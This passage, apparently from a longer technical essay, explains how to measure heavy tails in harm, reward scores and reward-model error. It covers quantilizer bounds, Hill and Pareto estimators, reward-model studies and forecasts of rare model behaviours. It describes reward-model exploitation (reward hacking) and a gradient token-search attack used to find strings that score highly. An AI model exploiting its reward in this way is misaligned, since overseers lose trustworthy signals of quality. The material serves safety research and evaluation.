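The guarantee follows from how little this can change any rule's chances. Picking from the top 1% makes each of those rules 100 times as likely as under a random choice and rules out the rest. In general, no candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Provided that harm is never negative,

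E[L under the quantilizer] ≤ E[L under the base distribution] / q

The bound doesn't depend on tails or on whether harm is related to the score. Best-of-n has a similar bound with n in place of 1/q, so for the best of 10,000 rules it allows 10,000 times the base level of harm. A KL penalty gives no comparable protection, because it can let a rare output become millions of times as likely with only a small increase in the penalty.

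In the earlier example with exponential scores and expected harm of b²/20, a random rule causes an average harm of 0.4.

| Fraction q | Average score | Average harm | Bound on average harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 11.2 | 6.5 | 40 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 12.7 | 400 | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 20.4 | 21.1 | 4,000 | −0.6 |

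A quantilizer can therefore still select too strongly. But the hospital can use the bound to choose q without knowing how harm depends on the score. If it knows only that random rules cause an average harm of 0.4, it gets the best guarantee by picking from the top 20%. The expected value is then at least 3.2, and in this example it is 3.7. The true harm is below the bound because it is spread over many rules. The bound is exact when all the harm comes from rules within the top fraction q.

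To use the guarantee, the hospital needs to know the average harm of random rules. It could estimate this from trials of randomly chosen rules, but if losses are heavy-tailed, most estimates will be too low. The bound on harm from picking among the top 20% would then be higher than the hospital believes.

The same reasoning limits the probability of a large loss:

P(L > x under the quantilizer) ≤ P(L > x under the base distribution) / q

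A quantilizer's limit on the probability of large losses is useful even when expected harm is infinite. The quantilizer can make large losses up to 1/q times as likely as they were under the base distribution, but it can't give them a smaller tail exponent.

Both bounds depend on the base distribution being reasonably safe. If one in 1,000 of the vendor's rules would be disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick a disastrous rule up to one time in ten.

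## How to measure each of the three tails

To use a quantilizer, the hospital has to estimate how much harm a random rule causes, and to predict the result of hard selection, it has to estimate the tail of the simulator's error. It has limited data for both. The same statistical tools work for harm, scores and errors, but each needs different data, and errors are the hardest to observe.

### Quantile plots, the Hill estimator and threshold fits

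A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution. Suppose the hospital sorts its 10,000 scores from highest to lowest. If they came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the 100th highest would be about ln(100) = 4.6 and the tenth highest about ln(1,000) = 6.9. The hospital then plots each actual score against the value expected for its rank. Exponential scores with any mean lie close to a straight line. A heavy tail makes the top of the plot curve upwards, and a tail lighter than exponential makes it curve downwards.

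Exponential data curve upwards on a normal quantile plot, so an upward curve there shows only that the tail is heavier than a normal one. An exponential quantile plot separates light tails from heavy ones, but its highest points are unreliable. In exponential data, the gap between the highest and second-highest values is more than three times the mean in about one sample in 20, however large the sample.

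The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, measures the exponent of a power-law tail. If losses above some level u follow a power law with exponent a, the logarithm of (loss ÷ u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The estimator therefore averages these logarithms over the k largest losses, using the next largest loss as u, and takes the reciprocal to estimate a.

Suppose the hospital has records of 200 adverse events, and the six worst cost 90, 41, 30, 22, 18 and 15 life-years. With k = 5, u is 15:

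| Loss | Loss ÷ 15 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.00 | 1.79 |
| 41 | 2.73 | 1.01 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

The logarithms average 0.81, so the estimated exponent is 1/0.81, or about 1.2. The standard error of the average is roughly 0.81/√5 = 0.36. Within two standard errors of the average, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.65 to about 12, so five events are too few to tell whether the mean loss is finite. Cutting the standard error to a tenth of the estimate takes k = 100, which is half of the hospital's records. Many of those events would be ordinary ones that don't follow the power law, and they would bias the estimate.

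Analysts usually plot the estimate for every k and look for a range where it stays level. The estimate can be unsteady, as with the exponents for nuclear accidents given earlier, which moved between 0.49 and 0.76 as the number of accidents changed.

The Hill estimator also gives a positive number for data that don't follow a power law. For exponential data, the average logarithm is about 0.18 in the top 1%, which would correspond to a power law with exponent 5.5, and it is still 0.10 in the top 0.01%. The only sign of a light tail is that this average falls slowly towards zero as the cutoff rises.

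Another weakness is that the Hill estimate depends on where zero is. If the hospital added 100 to every loss in the table, the estimated exponent would rise from 1.2 to 5.5. This isn't a problem for losses, which have a natural zero. But the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons between answers have an arbitrary zero, so their Hill estimate is partly arbitrary too.

Threshold-exceedance fits avoid both problems. One picks a high threshold u and fits the amounts y by which values exceed it to a generalised Pareto distribution:

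P(Y > u + y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power law with exponent 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means the values have an upper limit. Adding a constant to all the data changes only u, but the estimate of ξ is less precise than the Hill estimator's. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill. With k = 100 exceedances and ξ = 0.2, that is 0.12 instead of 0.02.

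A tail can be heavy even if ξ is zero. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its ξ tends to zero as the threshold rises. Near the top 1% of the standard lognormal, ξ is still about 0.25, the same as for a power law with exponent 4.

### The data that each tail needs

For harm, the hospital needs records of how severe its adverse events were. These estimators use only the largest losses, so unreported sprained ankles matter little compared with severe cases hidden in sealed legal settlements, or losses that an insurer recorded only up to a payment cap. The hospital should also count one fault that injures 40 patients as one event, because the 40 losses are not independent.

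Measuring the tail of the scores requires no labels, so the hospital can run the simulator on as many rules as it can generate, provided that they come from the base distribution it will select from. If the rewards for a language model's answers are normal for each prompt but more spread out for some prompts than for others, pooling them across prompts can make them look heavy-tailed. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the tail for each prompt is the relevant one.

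To measure the tail of the errors, the hospital needs to know the true values of some high-scoring rules as well as their scores. Suppose it can try 200 rules on real patients. If it picks them at random, about two will be in the top 1% by score, and there is a 13% chance that none will. But the highest-scoring of 100 randomly drawn rules comes from that top 1% nearly two-thirds of the time. The hospital would learn more by trying all 100 rules in the top 1% of its list and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

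This sample would miss a disastrous rule with a mediocre score, but the hospital wouldn't adopt such a rule. A more serious problem is that a trial can mislabel a rule. If a rule's losses are heavy-tailed, most short trials will make it look better than it is, for the same reason that most short accident records do.

### Reward models tested in 2024

Kwa and colleagues used quantile plots and the Hill estimator on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens. They scored these texts with Starling.

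The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. They were skewed to the left and bent downwards on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate never levelled off.

The Hill estimate for Starling's scores on random strings was near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 would mean an exponent of 5, but exponential data can give almost the same figure, so the result is ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random strings.

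A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, which training can make common. The researchers therefore also searched directly for high-scoring strings using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of an attack that finds text to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The method starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The researchers ran it for 1,000 rounds.

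The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged −0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. That is roughly the log-probability of a particular string of 133 tokens if one picks each token at random from a list of 24,000. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

and its average score would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. (Two signs in the printed calculation are wrong, but its totals are right.) With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead write only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary texts. If scores are normal, those average almost five standard deviations above the mean. For the string to gain one unit of score per nat, it would have to score more than 1,300.

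So this search found none of the easy exploits that a heavy tail makes possible. But it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim to have ruled such exploits out. The TOMPA attack described earlier did find abnormally high rewards in a newer reward model.

These models have finitely many inputs, so there is a highest possible score, and a tail can be heavy only approximately, over some range. A sample may not show where that range ends. For example, if scores follow a Pareto distribution with P(U > x) = x⁻³, 99% of samples of 10,000 contain no score above 100, and those samples would look the same if scores stopped at 100. But with that limit, raising the average score by 15 would take about 1.9 nats of KL divergence instead of almost none.

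### Adjusting caution to the scores

Some methods estimate the tail while the model is in use and adjust how they select answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes one that needs no labels. For each prompt, the method generates N answers, scores them with a reward model, estimates the tail of those scores and selects more cautiously if the estimated tail is heavy.

The method uses an unusual definition of "heavy". It first divides the scores by their maximum possible value so that they lie between 0 and 1, and then looks at the gap between each score r and 1. The model for small gaps is

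P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

and a large κ counts as a heavy tail. With κ = 10, half of all answers score above 0.999. With κ = 0.1, only one answer in 1,000 scores above 0.5. A heavy-tailed prompt in this sense is one where many answers score close to the maximum, not one where a few scores are far above the rest.

The term comes from the quantity 1/(1 − r), which has a power-law tail with exponent 1/κ, so the Hill estimator applies to it. For the scores themselves, κ corresponds to −ξ in a threshold fit, so the prompts that the method treats as heaviest have the most negative ξ and are furthest from having a heavy tail in the usual sense.

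The estimate also depends on the maximum chosen for the scaling. Suppose the five highest scores for a prompt are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. If the maximum is 10, the gaps between it and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and κ is 0.81. With a maximum of 20, the same scores give a κ of 0.19.

Once it has κ, the method sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, which partly offsets the effect of the scaling. It then picks one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α−1)), where a smaller λ favours high scores more strongly. As α approaches 1, this becomes e^(r/λ), the weighting that goes with a KL penalty. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which goes with a chi-squared penalty.

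The weights change unevenly with α. With λ = 0.01, a value used in one of the paper's tests, an answer scoring 1.0 is about 22,000 times as likely as one scoring 0.9 when α approaches 1. That ratio falls to 2.6 at α = 1.1, 1.2 at α = 1.5 and 1.1 at α = 2. The median prompt has α = 1.5, so at this λ the method treats most prompts almost as cautiously as it can.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote between 1 and 1,024 answers to each question, and four reward models scored them. In the results they highlight, best-of-n and its softer version raised accuracy at first and then lowered it as the number of answers grew. The fixed cautious rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also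 avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule.

The new method's advantage varied. With Mistral-7B on MATH and one reward model, it beat all the other methods. In another combination it only matched best-of-n, and in a third it performed like the cautious rule. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended requests, but that test used another reward model as a substitute for true quality.

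These results can't come from detecting errors, because the method uses only scores. It would set the same α in both of the swapped cases discussed earlier, where the same scores have opposite explanations. Its theory takes the size of the reward model's error as given and analyzes how much a selection rule could amplify it. The paper's model implies that heavy-tailed prompts have little room for improvement, although the paper describes them as having plenty. At κ = 10, the average score is already 0.91, so caution can give up at most 0.09 in score.

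When dozens of answers score almost the same, the differences between them are probably mostly noise, which may be a good reason to be cautious. But the cautious and optimistic rules in the comparison fix α at 2 or near 1, so part of the gain might come from using a value in between. Giving every prompt the same intermediate α, or shuffling the estimated values among prompts, could test this.

The estimates are also noisy. The method applies the Hill estimator to the top √N scores. With 64 answers, that is eight scores, which gives a standard error of about 35% of κ. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than 50 answers and about prompts where the scores form several clusters.

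### Checking the top ranks with labels

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use labels instead. They rank the answers to each prompt by score and ask how often the answers at each rank are correct. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers that outscore a fraction u of the others. Best-of-n then has an average true value of

∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

The factor n u^(n−1) concentrates on the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time. The formula uses only ranks, so taking logarithms of the scores or cubing them makes no difference. This avoids the Hill estimator's problems with scale and zero. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve for best-of-n has no more peaks and troughs than Q, so if accuracy falls as n grows, Q must fall somewhere.

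Their main statistic, the tail excess, is the average true value of the top-ranked answers minus the average true value of all answers. They calculated it for 13 reward models on five sets of problems with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per set. The top-ranked answers were the four with the highest scores for each prompt. Of the 65 combinations of reward model and problem set, six had a negative tail excess, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

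| Reward model | Correct program outscores incorrect one | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

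The last row is Starling 7B-alpha, the reward model whose scores for chat text looked light-tailed in 2024. On these programming problems, picking an answer at random would work better than picking the one Starling scores highest. The two results don't conflict, because the texts were different, but they show that a light-tailed score guarantees little.

The incorrect programs at the top looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and they were more likely to parse as valid Python and to include a description of the function. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only associations.

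The result also depends on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the tail excess was +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on those by Claude 3 Haiku.

A negative tail excess suggests that the error depends on the true value, not that it has a heavy tail. If the two were independent, choosing high scorers could never do worse than chance, as shown earlier, so the tail excess would be at least zero, apart from sampling noise. For the same reason, the tail excess can miss catastrophic Goodhart. For example, if half of all answers are correct and the reward model adds an independent t₃ error, accuracy under best-of-n peaks at n = 11 and then falls back towards 50%, but the top ranks are never worse than average.

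Gui and colleagues have two other tools for that case. The first is to stop at the smallest n where another answer no longer raises accuracy in the labelled data, which works if Q has a single peak. The second is to plot the logarithm of the fraction of incorrect answers that score above x. Incorrect answers have a true value of 0, so their scores consist entirely of error and the plot shows the error's tail directly. If correct answers score one unit higher on average and errors are independent, the slope at large x determines the accuracy approached as n grows. With half of all answers correct, accuracy goes to 100% if the plot keeps getting steeper, levels off at 73% if the slope settles at −1, and returns to 50% if the plot flattens out. They didn't try this on the 65 combinations, because 32 answers per prompt are too few.

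To test whether the tail excess is useful for choosing n, they split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess in one half was negative, they capped n at the value that worked best there and measured the gain in the other half. Across both splits of the 65 combinations, a cap chosen in this way was clearly worthwhile in nine cases out of 130. They then asked how well different statistics picked out those nine, measured by the chance that a statistic ranks a random one of them above a random other case:

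| Statistic | Needs labels? | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | yes | 98% |
| How often correct answers outscore incorrect ones | yes | 97% |
| Spread of the highest scores | no | 36% |

The spread of the scores did no better than chance, given its margin of error. This fits the argument that one can't identify the error from scores alone. But the tail excess did hardly better than an ordinary test of ranking accuracy, because in four of the six failures in the first table, the reward model scored incorrect programs higher than correct ones overall. One could therefore see the problem without looking at the top ranks.

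In one of the paper's simulations, where bad answers had more variable errors, best-of-n performance still clearly declined even though the score ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. On the six failures, capping n raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with n = 32, and so did a softer selection rule based on ranks.

Labels for a limited number of answers can't show that a larger n is safe. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 100,000. The chance of drawing such an answer is 0.03% with n = 32, but 63% with n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any accuracy curve up to some n, there is another curve that is almost identical up to that point and later returns to the average. In one of their simulations, accuracy rose up to n = 512 even though it must eventually fall, because the errors came from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

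They could not compare their method with Best-of-Tails, because the reward models in their data give scores with no known maximum to scale by. The two methods would also suit different situations. The hospital could use Best-of-Tails on the day it receives the rules, but it would have to run trials before calculating a tail excess.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers face a similar problem when they estimate how often a model will do something dangerous. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no dangerous responses, but the deployed model answers millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. It fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest of these probabilities and extrapolates to more queries than anyone has tested.

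This works better than counting failures because a probability can be informative even when the behaviour never occurs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test queries, ten have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one of those has a probability above 10⁻⁶. (For a specific response, one can calculate such small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.) If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴ and one in 100,000 exceeds 1%. The model would then show the behaviour once or twice per million queries. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly not have seen it.

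The forecast is sensitive to the fit. In this example, the fraction of queries with a probability above p is proportional to p^(−1/2), so the Hill estimator should give an average logarithm of 2. If the developer bases the estimate on the ten largest probabilities, its standard error is 2/√10, or 0.63. Within one standard error either way, the forecast probability for the one-in-100,000 query ranges from 0.05% to 18%.

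*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* says its method could still be improved, for example by adding uncertainty estimates and checking whether the test queries reach far enough into the tail. The test queries must also resemble the ones users will send. According to the paper, past usage or a small beta test will hopefully supply suitable queries for many risks. The paper also suggests monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment, so that developers can update the forecast as real queries arrive.

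A different approach is to search for queries that produce the behaviour, much as Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings. A search can find failures that a random sample would miss, but it doesn't measure how often users will run into them.

These forecasts estimate only how often a named behaviour occurs, so the severity of the harm has to be measured with other data. They also apply only to the model under test. If the developer later adds best-of-n selection, the probability of a given response can rise by a factor of up to n. With n = 100, a behaviour forecast to occur once or twice per million queries could occur up to 200 times per million if the reward model scores it highly.
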